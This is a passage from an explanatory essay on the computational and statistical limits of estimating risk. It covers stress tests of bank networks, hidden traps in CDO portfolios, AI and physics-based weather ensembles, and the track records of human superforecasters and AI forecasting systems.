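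This result assumes that some problems in PPAD have no polynomial-time algorithm. This is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, but it does not involve the refuted Exponential Time Hypothesis. The main support for the assumption comes from cryptography. *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (Batziou, Hollender and colleagues, 2026) lists many results showing that PPAD is hard if certain cryptographic methods are secure, including several based on lattice problems and on repeated squaring. A fast algorithm for PPAD would break all of these assumptions or combinations of assumptions.

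Forward sampling is therefore harder to use on a bank network with swaps than on pinball. Sampling is practical only if each run takes little computation, and in a network with swaps, computing the effects of even a single known shock may be intractable.

### Searching for the most damaging shock

A regulator may want not only an average but also a guarantee that at most a certain number of banks will fail if the total fall in asset prices stays within a given limit. *Sensitivity and Computational Complexity in Financial Networks* (Hemenway and Khanna, 2015) studies this problem in a different model, in which institutions own shares in one another and in outside assets. An institution whose value falls below a threshold suffers a further loss, for instance because investors lose confidence in it. The regulator knows every holding and can quickly compute which institutions fail after any particular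 fall in prices, but finding the fall that does the most damage is difficult.

The proof uses a network with two layers. Each bank in the first layer owns one asset and fails if that asset's price drops slightly. Each bank in the second layer owns shares in many first-layer banks and fails if, say, 20 of them fail. If the total fall in prices is just enough to ruin 20 first-layer banks, a second-layer bank fails only if it owns shares in all 20. The most damaging shock therefore hits the 20 first-layer banks that have the most owners in common.

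Finding the largest such group, with equal numbers of banks from both layers and every possible link between them, is an NP-hard problem called balanced biclique. The difficulty comes entirely from the thresholds, because the network contains no derivatives or circular ownership. With 100 first-layer banks, there are about 5 × 10^20 ways to choose 20. A computer that checked a million of them per second would need 17 million years to check them all.

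Sampling shocks can give the right average and still miss the worst case entirely. Suppose that one set of 20 banks would bring down 1,000 second-layer banks and every other set would bring down none. A regulator who tries random sets will estimate the average number of second-layer failures as zero. That is almost exactly right, since the true average is 1,000 divided by 5 × 10^20. But as a statement about the worst case, zero is wrong by 1,000 banks. (In such a lopsided network, someone could find the dangerous set by looking for banks with unusually many owners. Hemenway and Khanna's theorem is about networks in which the holdings are too tangled for that.)

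The average is the better guide if prices fall at random, because the disastrous combination will then never come up. It is a poor guide if all 20 assets are mortgages in the same city, or if someone is trying to cause a crisis. Hemenway and Khanna point out that their result does not involve probabilities. They write that a stress test with an accurate model of how prices move might estimate the likely number of failures, even though no feasible test can reliably find an unlikely shock that would do far more harm.

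The exact version of their result needs only P ≠ NP. They also argue that even a rough estimate of the maximum is too hard to compute, under the stronger assumption that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^(3/4+ε)) for some small ε above zero. The new 3-SAT algorithms are slower than that for large puzzles, so they don't refute this assumption. The assumption also follows from the Satisfiability Hypothesis that Brunner and colleagues propose using.

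Hemenway and Khanna found a separate problem with information. When institutions own most of each other, the same outside assets count towards several balance sheets, and small stakes can be surprisingly valuable. In one of their networks, if outside investors hold at least 5% of each institution, a 1% stake in one institution is worth about 9% of all the underlying assets. A regulator who records the wrong owner for that stake will misjudge the value of two institutions by that amount, and a better computer would not correct the error.

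### Risk that a seller has hidden

A dangerous combination of holdings may arise by accident, but in the derivatives market someone can profit from creating one and hiding it. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) showed that derivatives can increase the cost of dealing with a better-informed seller. Economists had expected them to reduce it, because pooling many loans should make the quality of any single loan matter less. A shorter article with the same title explains the argument using a simplified collateralized debt obligation (CDO), a product that pays out according to how a pool of loans performs.

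Suppose a bank sells 1,000 CDOs, each based on 100 loans. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume every ordinary loan has a 50% chance of default. A CDO pays in full unless more than 65 of its loans default, which has a probability of about 0.1%. The loans come from 2,000 classes, such as borrowers in one region with similar credit scores, and no CDO contains two loans from the same class. The bank secretly knows that every loan in 40 of these classes will default.

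If the bank mixes the loans at random, pooling protects the buyers, because each pool gets about two bad loans and its chance of failure rises only to about 0.2%. But the bank could put 30 bad loans into each of 66 pools. Each of those CDOs would then have about a 45% chance of failing, so the buyers should expect around 30 failures instead of two.

The bank may even publish a full list of which loans are in which pool. A buyer with unlimited computing power could check every set of 40 classes to see whether its loans are concentrated in a few pools, but there are about 10^84 such sets. In this small example, the buyer could instead count how often each pair of classes appears together, because two bad classes share about 37 pools, whereas random mixing would give them two or three. This pattern is fainter in larger pools. In a pool of 10,000 loans, the number of defaults typically varies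 by only about 50, so 300 extra bad loans, or 3% of the pool, have the same effect as 30% did in the pool of 100.

Arora and colleagues show that detecting such a trap is equivalent to the planted dense subgraph problem. The network has a point for each class and each CDO, and a link wherever a CDO contains a loan from a class. The task is to tell a random network from one in which someone has added links within a hidden group of points. If no polynomial-time algorithm can do this, real buyers cannot tell honest portfolios from rigged ones. For some parameter values, the resulting loss can exceed the total value of the bad loans. Buyers may be unable to prove the tampering even afterwards, and an honest seller has no known simple way to prove that a portfolio contains no trap.

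This assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP because it requires typical random networks to be hard, not just the worst ones. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not contradict it, and researchers still rely on a close relative, the planted clique conjecture. That conjecture concerns networks in which coin tosses decide which pairs of n points are linked, and someone then secretly links every pair within a small group. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) uses the conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can detect groups much smaller than √n, which is 1,000 points in a network of a million. *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (2026) bases public-key encryption partly on a version of the conjecture.

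However, one common argument for such conjectures became weaker in July 2026. Researchers often test whether simple statistics, such as the number of triangles in a network, reveal a hidden pattern. According to the low-degree conjecture, if none of them does, no fast algorithm can find the pattern once the data contain some noise. *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2026) gives counterexamples, in which a fast algorithm easily detects patterns that these statistics miss. The counterexamples do not solve the planted clique or dense subgraph problems, but they show that this kind of evidence can be misleading. The assumption about hidden traps is probably the least secure of those behind these results on banks.

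### Replies to the hardness results

In practice, regulators choose a set of bad scenarios, such as a deep recession, and calculate the losses in each, rather than searching through every possible shock. This calculation is easy for ordinary debts and useful for checking whether banks would survive events that the regulator considers plausible, but it does not bound the losses in scenarios outside the set.

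Real networks may also be much easier than the worst case. Schuldenzucker and colleagues cite stress tests with 123 and 144 banks. Networks of that size are too large for exhaustive search but small compared with some NP-hard problems that people have solved. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes the search for the shortest round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a route 855,597 units long. By June, researchers had proved that no route could be more than 69 units shorter, a gap of less than 0.01%. In May 2004 they finished proving that Helsgaun's route was the shortest, which took the equivalent of 85 years of work by one computer.

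A regulator could likewise publish the most damaging shock found so far, together with a proven ceiling on the damage from any other. If the gap between them were small, the ceiling would be useful even though the general problem is NP-hard. There is no guarantee that the gap will be small for a given network, but there is also no reason to expect an ordinary banking network to resemble the computationally hard cases. This argument is less convincing for rigged derivatives, because the seller chooses the portfolio and has a reason to choose a hard one.

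Finally, governments can make the risk easier to compute by changing the rules. Schuldenzucker and colleagues traced the difficulty to "naked" swaps, whose holders are not also owed money by the bank whose default the swap covers. If every holder must also hold a matching amount of that bank's debt, its gain on the swap only offsets its loss on the debt, so no bank profits from another's failure. A solution then always exists, and a simple algorithm finds an approximate one in time polynomial in the size of the network and the accuracy required. Schuldenzucker and colleagues cite a New York insurance regulator's estimate that about 80% of swaps were naked, so such a rule would affect most of the market, although later reforms may have reduced that share. For CDOs, Arora and colleagues showed that a different design can prevent tampering, at least in their simplified setting.

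## Weather: estimating uncertainty with ensembles

A bank regulator may have every contract and still be unable to compute what follows from them. Weather forecasters do their computations routinely, but with incomplete information, because nobody knows the exact current state of the whole atmosphere. A weather model also divides the air into boxes, often about 25 kilometres wide, so it can represent single clouds and gusts only by approximate rules. Forecasters therefore face both an uncertain starting state and model error, although the physics is well known. But they have the great advantage of learning within days how wrong each forecast was.

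### Why better measurements may not extend a forecast

In ordinary chaos, every thousandfold improvement in measurement adds the same number of days to a forecast. Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, proposed that in the atmosphere each such improvement adds less time than the last. Air moves on every scale, from gusts to storms thousands of kilometres across, and errors in the small motions spread to larger ones. Small motions also change faster. A thundercloud may last only an hour, while a large storm lasts for days. An error at a smaller scale therefore takes less time to reach the next scale up.

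These times can add up to a finite total. Suppose that an error takes five days to spread to the largest weather systems from systems half their size. In the kind of turbulence that Lorenz emphasised, halving the size of an eddy cuts its characteristic time to about 63%, so the previous step takes 3.1 days, the one before that 2.0 days, and so on. However many smaller steps are included, the total never exceeds 5/(1 − 0.63), or about 13.5 days. A forecaster who measures everything down to a thousandth of the size of the largest systems has 13.4 days before errors reach those systems. Measuring another thousand times more finely adds only about three hours.

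Meteorologists call this the real butterfly effect. Physics Today's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* points out that Lorenz's more famous 1963 model cannot show it, because its equations don't describe how flows of different sizes interact. Small errors in that model grow at the same average rate whatever their size, whereas in the real butterfly effect smaller errors grow faster. Palmer's *Quantum Reality, Complex Numbers and the Meteorological Butterfly Effect* therefore treats the finite horizon as quite different from the chaos of systems with few variables.

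Lorenz's result depends on how much energy the small motions have. If energy drops too steeply as motions get smaller, small eddies turn no faster than large ones, each step in the error's growth takes about as long as the last, and the total time has no limit. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* describes the theory as widely accepted but the model behind it as less so. The main objection is that Lorenz used an equation for two-dimensional flow with an energy spectrum that falls off more gently than such flow would normally produce. The limit on prediction is also not quite absolute, because viscosity smooths out the smallest motions in air, and errors below that size would grow in the ordinary way. But no network of instruments could measure the atmosphere that finely.

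Forecasts may also fail because of large-scale errors in their starting conditions, before any error spreads up from the smallest scales. Durran and Gingrich (2014) compared their version of the theory with detailed simulations of two winter storms, in which the starting errors were greatest at the largest scales. They concluded that such errors may often be what limits regional forecasts.

Large-scale weather is usually estimated to be predictable for about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) attributes this figure to ordinary exponential error growth, although people often credit it to Lorenz. In 1966 Jule Charney and colleagues reported that errors in an early global model doubled every five days, which makes them about seven times as large after two weeks. In later experiments, researchers treated one run of a detailed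 model as the truth and a slightly altered run as the forecast. The two runs stopped resembling each other after about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 days in the tropics.

The two-week figure applies to the broad flow of air several kilometres up, which meteorologists track by the height at which the pressure falls to 500 hectopascals. Other forecasts fail much sooner. *Predictability of Global AI Weather Models* (Kieu, 2024) gives a limit of one to two days for local rainfall and one to three days for the intensity of a tropical cyclone that has reached full strength.

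### How forecasters build an ensemble

Before making a forecast, a weather centre has to estimate the current state of the atmosphere from scattered observations. This is a conditioning problem with millions of unknowns, and no efficient method can solve every problem of this kind unless P equals NP. Forecasters manage because they start from a good guess, their forecast from a few hours earlier, and only need to correct it towards the new observations.

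The corrected state still contains errors, so the centre runs its model many times from slightly different starting states. This set of forecasts is called an ensemble, and its spread estimates the uncertainty. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs IFS, a leading physics-based ensemble with 50 members. The method is forward sampling, as for pinball, except that nobody knows the right distribution of starting states.

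Adding plain random noise to the starting state tends to produce forecasts that stay too close together. In *Huge Ensembles Part I*, Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2024) instead used an older technique called bred vectors. They ran the model twice from the state of the atmosphere a few time steps before the forecast began, once with added noise and once without. The difference between the two runs consists mostly of the errors that grow fastest. They shrank this difference to a realistic size, added it to the next state and repeated the process. Adding the final difference to the present state gives one ensemble member, and subtracting it gives another.

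An ensemble also has to allow for model error. Physics-based ensembles often vary the approximate rules for clouds and other small processes. Mahesh and colleagues instead trained 29 neural networks that differed only in the random numbers they started from. Each network learned to predict the atmosphere six hours ahead by training on nearly four decades of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. Feeding a network its own output extends the forecast by six hours each time.

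Mahesh and colleagues needed both multiple networks and bred vectors. When they used all the networks without bred vectors, the forecasts were too similar in the first days. When they used bred vectors with a single network, the forecasts were too similar at three to five days.

### Checking the odds against the weather

If an ensemble is well calibrated, the actual weather is statistically like one more member. The members' typical distance from their average should then match the typical error of that average, so forecasters check that the ratio of distance to error is near 1. A lower ratio means the ensemble is overconfident. They also check that extreme heat, for example, occurs on about 30% of the occasions when the ensemble gave it a 30% chance.

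The continuous ranked probability score is a common score for the whole distribution, and lower is better. It is the average distance between the members and the actual outcome, minus half the average distance between two members drawn at random. For example, if three members predict 20, 22 and 24 degrees and the temperature turns out to be 23, the members miss by 1.67 degrees on average. Two random draws, which may pick the same member twice, differ by 1.78 degrees on average, so the score is 1.67 − 0.89, or 0.78. If all three members had predicted 22 degrees, the score would have been 1.

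In forecasts for 2020, a 58-member version of the neural network ensemble scored about as well on four of five variables as IFS did when forecasting 12 to 18 hours further ahead. For most variables, its spread was too small early in the forecast but nearly matched the error at longer range.

These tests mostly examine one variable at one place. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues warn in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* (2026) that an ensemble can get each variable right separately but get their combinations wrong. For example, if two neighbouring valleys each have a 10% chance of flooding, the chance that both flood could be anything from zero to 10%, and an emergency planner needs to know that combined chance.

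### Why 50 members cannot resolve a rare event

Suppose the true probability of a dangerous heatwave is 2%. If the N members of an ensemble are independent draws, the standard error of the estimated probability is √(0.02 × 0.98/N). For 50 members this is 2.0 percentage points, as large as the probability itself. On average one member will contain the heatwave, but there is a 36% chance that none will and a 26% chance that two or more will. The forecaster may therefore report 0%, 2%, 4% or more for the same danger.

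With 7,424 members, the standard error falls to 0.16 percentage points. About 148 members will contain the heatwave, and 95% of the estimates will lie between 1.7% and 2.3%.

Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Huge Ensembles Part II*, built an ensemble of exactly that size by running each of the 29 networks from 256 starting states. They repeated this for each of the 92 days from June to August 2023, then the hottest summer on record. One 15-day forecast took about a minute on a single graphics processor. Together, the forecasts simulated about 28,000 years of weather and used 18,432 processor-hours, compared with about 119,000 to train the networks. But the 12 saved variables filled two petabytes, and moving that much data was difficult.

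They chose the ensemble's size to reach forecasts about four standard deviations from its average. Fifty members reach only about two standard deviations, and reaching five would take around a million members, because rarer weather takes more samples to find, as longer stays do in pinball.

For ordinary forecasts the extra members hardly helped. The overall score improved by less than about 5% compared with 58 members. The gain came at the hot end of the distribution. When extreme heat did occur, the part of the forecast above the threshold for extreme heat scored about 20% better. (That score can flatter a model that predicts heat too often, but the huge ensemble did not do worse on the overall scores, as such a model would.)

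For example, in a forecast for Shreveport, Louisiana, ten days ahead, 10 of the small ensemble's 58 members predicted extreme heat, or 17%, with a 95% interval from 8.6% to 28%. In the huge ensemble, 1,340 of 7,424 members did, or 18%, with an interval from 17.1% to 18.9%. The estimate barely changed, but someone deciding whether to open cooling centres could now rule out 10% and 25% as the model's probability of extreme heat.

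That interval covers only sampling error, as Mahesh and colleagues acknowledge. It would be wider if it also accounted for the choice of networks. All 7,424 members come from 29 networks, and if one network is slightly too warm, all 256 of its runs will share that bias. The ensemble therefore samples at most 29 possible model errors, and all 29 networks have the same design and training data.

### The heat extremes of 2023

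On 23 August 2023, heat and humidity made Kansas City feel like 43 °C. In forecasts made ten days earlier, no IFS member predicted both the temperature and the humidity, but some members of the huge ensemble did. Others predicted a hotter, drier day or no heatwave.

In *Surface temperature extremes produced by huge machine learning hindcasts of summer 2023*, Risser, Mahesh and colleagues (2026) found that 5.8% of the observed temperatures over land fell outside the range predicted by the IFS ensemble, while 0.6% fell outside the range predicted by the huge ensemble.

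The huge ensemble's lower figure is still roughly 20 times what a perfect ensemble of its size would produce. In a perfect ensemble, reality is like one more draw, so it falls outside the range of N members with probability 2/(N + 1). That is 3.9% for 50 members, not far from the IFS figure, and about 0.03% for 7,424 members. A single summer is a small sample, because one heatwave can cause misses at thousands of neighbouring points. But a gap that large is hard to explain by chance, and more members from the same networks would be unlikely to close it.

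Risser and colleagues also tested an alternative that takes less computation than a huge ensemble. Extreme value theory supplies a family of curves for the largest values in a sample. Fitting one to 50 members lets a forecaster extrapolate to temperatures that none of them reached. They extrapolated to the level that only one member in a thousand should exceed. The resulting 95% intervals were about 3 °C wide on average, and more than 10 °C in places. When they fitted the curves to 58 members of their own ensemble, the 95% intervals contained the value from the full ensemble over only 91.7% of the land.

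For about 30% of the land, including much of Greenland and northern Russia, the huge ensemble was hotter than the extrapolation from IFS, usually by 1 to 3 °C. Direct sampling avoids the assumptions behind the fitted curve, so it shows more accurately what a particular model predicts, but it does not prove that the real atmosphere could have become that hot. For example, the neural networks receive no direct information about the state of the land surface, although dry soil can make a heatwave worse.

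### Thirty days of skill, with the future known

Vonich and Hakim's study seems to contradict the two-week limit. They used GraphCast, a neural network for weather forecasting, and looked for the starting state that would have produced the best forecast.

They first ran GraphCast from the ERA5 state for a given date and compared the forecast with the actual weather. Because a neural network is a long chain of simple operations, a computer can work backwards through it to calculate how a small change to each number in the starting state would change the total error. They adjusted all the numbers slightly in the direction that reduced the error and ran the forecast again. They repeated this up to 100 times for the first two days of the forecast, then extended the comparison by three days and continued.

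For 732 starting times in 2020, this reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. When the starting state was fitted to the following 32 days for 61 of those times, forecasts of large-scale flow stayed useful for 27.5 days and detectably better than chance for 33 days.

A real forecaster could not do this, because the method needs the coming month's weather to choose the starting state. No general correction can replace it. When Vonich and Hakim averaged their corrections over all dates and added that average to each original state, the error fell by only 1–2%. Nearly all of the improvement came from corrections specific to each date, which they have no way to find in advance.

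Another obstacle is that the longest forecasts require more precision than any thermometer or satellite can supply. In GraphCast, the difference between two similar states doubles about once a day, so it could grow a billionfold over 30 days. Vonich and Hakim had to switch from 32-bit to 64-bit arithmetic for fits much beyond 14 days, because 32-bit numbers keep only about seven decimal digits.

They still regard the result as evidence about the atmosphere itself. They argue that because the forecasts followed the real weather, there must be starting states that produce skillful forecasts for a month, and that rapid error growth at small scales may only weakly affect large ones. The corrections were about as large as typical errors in estimates of the present state. On average, they strengthened tropical air circulation, which other evidence suggests is too weak in ERA5.

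But a GraphCast starting state contains around ten million numbers, and adjusting them can cancel faults in GraphCast as well as errors in the observations. To separate the two effects, Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted states to a different network, Pangu-Weather. The adjustments reduced the error after four days by 21% in Pangu-Weather, compared with 62% in GraphCast. Some of that gap arises because Pangu-Weather accepts only one of the two time steps they had adjusted, but much of the improvement in GraphCast probably came from correcting its own faults. They suggest a harder test, using a physics-based model that represents small-scale motions.

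### Forecasting models without the butterfly effect

A neural network may also mismeasure the limits of prediction because its own limits may differ from the atmosphere's. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) ran ensembles whose starting conditions differed by smaller and smaller amounts. In physics-based models, the tiniest differences grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two. In the standard AI models, small differences grew exponentially at the same modest rate as large ones, which means these models are chaotic but lack the real butterfly effect.

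Hassanzadeh and colleagues traced the cause using a simple system in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones, much as large storms interact with small gusts. They trained 12 identically designed networks on data with different amounts of detail. One was trained only on the slow variables, sampled at widely spaced times. It forecast them well, but errors in it grew about eight times too slowly. The network trained on all the detail reproduced the true error growth, but its forecasts were about seven times worse.

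They found a similar trade-off in Pangu-Weather, which has four versions that step forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. The 24-hour version gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days but did not reproduce the butterfly effect. The 1-hour version showed something like it, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. This test is harder to interpret than the first because the 1-hour version takes 24 times as many steps, each of which can add error. That version also produced too much small-scale variation.

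The proposed explanation is that a network trained on coarse data learns the average effect of small motions on large ones without tracking the small motions, so their rapidly growing errors do not carry over into its predictions. A network trained to predict the past from the present gave useful results up to 6.5 days back, even though small errors grow extremely fast when the physical equations are run backwards.

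Models designed to produce ensembles do somewhat better. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared four of them with IFS, using 50 members each. In all four, errors propagated from small scales to large ones, as they should. At scales of thousands of kilometres, the ensemble spread grew realistically after about the first 12 hours. But the models reproduced the rapid early growth at small scales poorly. At a scale of about 400 kilometres, the spread of one model, NeuralGCM-ENS, began at less than a tenth of the IFS spread and stayed below it for all five days of the comparison. The comparison used a single starting date, so it is better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it usually is.

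### How an accurate model can misjudge its own limits

A weather model's forecast accuracy is separate from how fast errors grow in it. An accurate forecast requires a good estimate of the large-scale weather, and the average effect of small motions may be enough to produce one. But a model can show how far ahead anyone could forecast only if two nearly identical states drift apart in it as fast as they would in the real atmosphere.

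The error may not show in everyday use. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that when the initial differences are as large as today's measurement errors, forecasts from AI and physics-based models spread at similar rates. Forecasters can also adjust the initial differences until the ensemble's spread matches its forecast error. Mahesh and colleagues did this by testing their bred vectors on the weather of 2018 to choose their size. An ensemble can therefore be well calibrated ten days ahead even if errors don't grow in it by the right mechanism.

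This mistake could lead a government to spend a great deal on satellites, because the model overstates how much better measurements would extend forecasts. In the earlier example, errors grow at a rate of 1 per day and the tolerance is 1,000 times the initial error, so the horizon is 6.9 days. If errors in a model grow eight times too slowly, as in the simple system, twin experiments with that model will give a horizon of 55 days. They will also indicate that a thousandfold improvement in measurement would add another 55 days, when it would really add 6.9, or only hours if Lorenz was right.

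This weakens the case for a month-long horizon, since GraphCast also lacks the rapid early error growth. Vonich and Hakim would reply that their forecasts matched real weather, so the missing growth may matter little at large scales. The disagreement is unresolved, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues also leave open how the missing growth affects probabilities several weeks ahead, where there is less evidence for tuning the models.

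### Errors that more runs do not remove

Sampling is now the easy part of measuring uncertainty about the weather. A trained neural network can produce thousands of forecasts in less than an hour on a large computer, and the calculation involves nothing like the exponential searches that make bank networks hard to bound.

Running a model more times makes its estimate more precise but does not reduce model error, so two models can still disagree however many times each is run. When Risser and colleagues compared IFS with 58 members of their own ensemble, the highest temperatures differed by more than 2 °C over more than half of the study area, although the two systems forecast about equally well. *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2025) also found that the choice of AI model determined almost all of an ensemble's accuracy and probabilistic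 skill, while the method of varying the starting states mainly affected the spread in the first days.

Some of this error can be corrected. In Risser and colleagues' comparison, nearly all of the disagreement was a steady shift. After they subtracted each ensemble's average, the two ensembles were statistically indistinguishable over 97% of the area, up from 22%. Forecasters can use past forecasts to measure and remove this kind of shift because they get new evidence every day.

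Forecast probabilities for rare events take far too long to check. If a forecaster correctly gives a town a 0.1% chance of extreme heat on each of 92 summer days, such heat will occur about once in 11 summers. Checking the probability to within about 10% takes around 100 occurrences, or more than 1,000 summers, and the climate will not stay the same for that long. Pooling data from many towns only partly helps, because a single heatwave covers hundreds of them at once.

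The satellite record is only about 50 years long, and Mahesh and colleagues point out that neural networks need some 40 years of data for training, which leaves little for independent checks. The training data are also least useful for predicting the events that matter most. Beucler and colleagues report that AI models can do worse than physics-based ones on record-breaking extremes, which by definition lie outside the range of the training data. Forecasters can use a huge ensemble to calculate the probability of such an event to three digits, but it may take decades to check whether even the first digit is right.

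## World events: probabilities from track records

Weather forecasters can build an ensemble because physics provides the equations for each run. There are no agreed equations for a coalition government, a trade war or a currency crisis, so a political or economic forecaster has no trusted model to run 18,400 times. Some forecasters still give useful probabilities for such events by counting past cases instead of simulating new ones. They compare their forecasts with what happened to find out how good their probabilities are.

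### Estimating without a simulation

To estimate the probability that a country's finance minister will leave office within a year, forecasters usually start with the base rate, which is how often this has happened in similar cases. If 40 of 200 comparable ministers left within a year, the base rate is 20%. This method is much like forward sampling, except that it uses real cases instead of simulated runs. With 200 cases the standard error is about 2.8 percentage points, and no computer can produce more cases. The forecaster also has to decide which ministers are comparable, and another reasonable choice might give 10% or 30%.

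The next step is to break the question into parts. The forecaster might give the government a 10% chance of falling, and the minister an 80% chance of leaving if it falls and a 10% chance if it survives. The minister's overall chance of leaving is then 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 17%. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) describes how Bill Flack, a highly accurate volunteer forecaster, used this technique to forecast whether an investigation of Yasser Arafat's remains would find traces of polonium. He began by asking what it would take for the answer to be yes, and what it would take for it to be no.

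Forecasters then revise their estimates as news arrives. If a coalition partner threatens to walk out, the chance that the government falls might rise to 40%. The minister's chance of leaving would become 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 38%.

Estimating the probability of a world event from the evidence is conditioning, which is NP-hard in a large belief network. Forecasters avoid this computation by following only a few factors and guessing at the rest. No theorem guarantees that their estimates are close to the right probabilities, so the only check is to compare many of them with what happened.

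### The Brier score

The usual measure is the Brier score, (f − x)², where f is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance scores (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, if it happens and 0.9², or 0.81, if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

The score rewards honesty. If an event has a true probability p, the average score for a forecast f is

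p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term on the right is zero only if f equals p. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance therefore expects to score 0.21 by saying 70% and 0.25 by exaggerating to 90%. No forecaster can remove the second term, p(1 − p), even with perfect knowledge of the odds.

Good calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. Suppose that 20% of the events on a long list happen. Someone who gives every event a 20% chance is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.16, but can't tell the likely events from the unlikely ones. A better forecaster might give a fifth of the events a 60% chance and the rest a 10% chance. If 60% of the first group and 10% of the second happen, this forecaster is equally well calibrated and scores 0.12.

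### Learning calibration from feedback

A forecaster can improve calibration without understanding why the events happened. Suppose a forecaster has said "90%" 200 times and the event followed 150 times, or 75% of the time. If the events are independent, the standard error of that frequency is about 3 percentage points, so bad luck is unlikely to explain the gap. The forecaster can now say 75% whenever a question feels like a 90% question. If the pattern continues, this improves the average score on those questions by (0.9 − 0.75)², or 0.0225.

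Correcting oneself in this way takes almost no computation, but it needs many similar questions and quick, clear answers. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* cites a 1992 list of professions by the psychologist James Shanteau. Those that performed well included weather forecasters, chess masters and accountants, while those that performed badly included intelligence analysts, stockbrokers and parole officers. Unlike a weather forecaster, an intelligence analyst faces a different problem each time and may never find out who was right.

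### The Good Judgment Project

The US intelligence community sponsored a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015 that gave political forecasters this kind of feedback. Six teams, each using its own method, gave probabilities for hundreds of geopolitical events, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. Typical questions were whether Greece would stay in the EU until June 2012 and whether North Korea would launch a new multistage missile before May 2014.

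The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. They recruited thousands of volunteers online and combined their answers into the team's official forecasts. They also ran experiments inside the tournament, including a randomised trial of a short training course. In *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues credit the victory to that training, to teams and prediction markets that rewarded careful reasoning, to better formulas for combining forecasts, and to elite teams of the best performers.

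The project called its most accurate 2% of volunteers superforecasters. If their accuracy had been luck, their scores should have fallen towards the average the following year. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* found that they stayed highly accurate two years in a row, across hundreds of questions on many topics.

The project used an older version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, so its scores are double those from the formula above. In the first year, superforecasters scored 0.25 (0.125 under the formula above) and the other forecasters scored 0.37 (0.185). *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* gives the superforecasters' score at the end of the second year as 0.07 (0.035), although the questions had changed and may have been easier. The project's best formula for combining forecasts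 put the probability on the correct side of 50% in 86% of its daily forecasts.

Superforecasters also saw further ahead. In a companion post, AI Impacts quotes the finding that, over all four years, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than regular forecasters looking 100 days ahead. (A 2015 paper by Mellers and colleagues compared how well the two groups told events that would happen from events that wouldn't. On that measure, superforecasters at 300 days matched regular forecasters at 60.)

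Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* reproduces a chart from the project's unpublished final report that goes slightly further. About 375 days before a question closed, regular forecasters did roughly no better than chance. Superforecasters did much better than chance, and about as well as they did at 125 days. These results are compatible with accuracy declining slowly over longer periods, but most of the project's forecasts were made only one to six months ahead.

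### Kahneman and Klein on predictable environments

In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about whether to trust expert intuition, set out what they agreed on. They wrote that experts can develop reliable intuition only in a high-validity environment, where the cues they can observe have stable relationships to what happens next, and only with long practice and rapid, unambiguous feedback. They thought medicine and firefighting had fairly high validity, and that individual stock prices and long-term political events had practically none.

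On this view, better training or more computing would not help, because long-term political forecasting fails for reasons outside the forecaster. Kahneman and Klein imagine that the three fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had all been female. The twentieth century would have gone very differently, but nobody could say how.

The thought experiment is good evidence that nobody in 1880 could have forecast the actual course of the century, but weaker evidence that nobody could have estimated the probabilities. A pinball's exit also depends on differences too small to measure, yet its odds are easy to estimate because a forecaster can run a model of the game repeatedly. A historian has only one twentieth century to study. If nothing we can observe today is related to politics in 25 years, the best forecast is the base rate. That forecast would be well calibrated if the base rate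 stayed the same, but it would not help anyone choose between two countries or two policies.

Kahneman and Klein relied on an earlier study by Tetlock, in which experts failed to beat well-informed newspaper readers. The experts forecast poorly, but the results show their accuracy declining slowly over five years rather than collapsing. According to Open Philanthropy, their stated probabilities missed the observed frequencies by about 15 percentage points for events one or two years away and 16 points for events mostly three to five years away. The share of the variation in outcomes that they predicted fell from about 16% to 13%. These results do not show how accuracy changes over longer periods.

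### AI forecasters in 2026

AI systems can now do most of what a superforecaster does. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), from the forecasting newsletter Telling the Future, describes speed as their main advantage. Its author, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, would need a week to do research that an AI agent can do in half an hour. The agent can therefore look up a base rate for nearly every part of a question where a person would have to guess. For example, Preseen's agent read election results in Amharic to answer a question about Ethiopia.

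ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares such systems with superforecasters. Some questions come from data series, such as economic statistics and share prices, while others come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms and more often concern one-off events. In the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (October 2025), the best model had a Brier score of 0.101 and superforecasters had 0.081, where lower is better. The institute projected that models would match superforecasters in late 2026.

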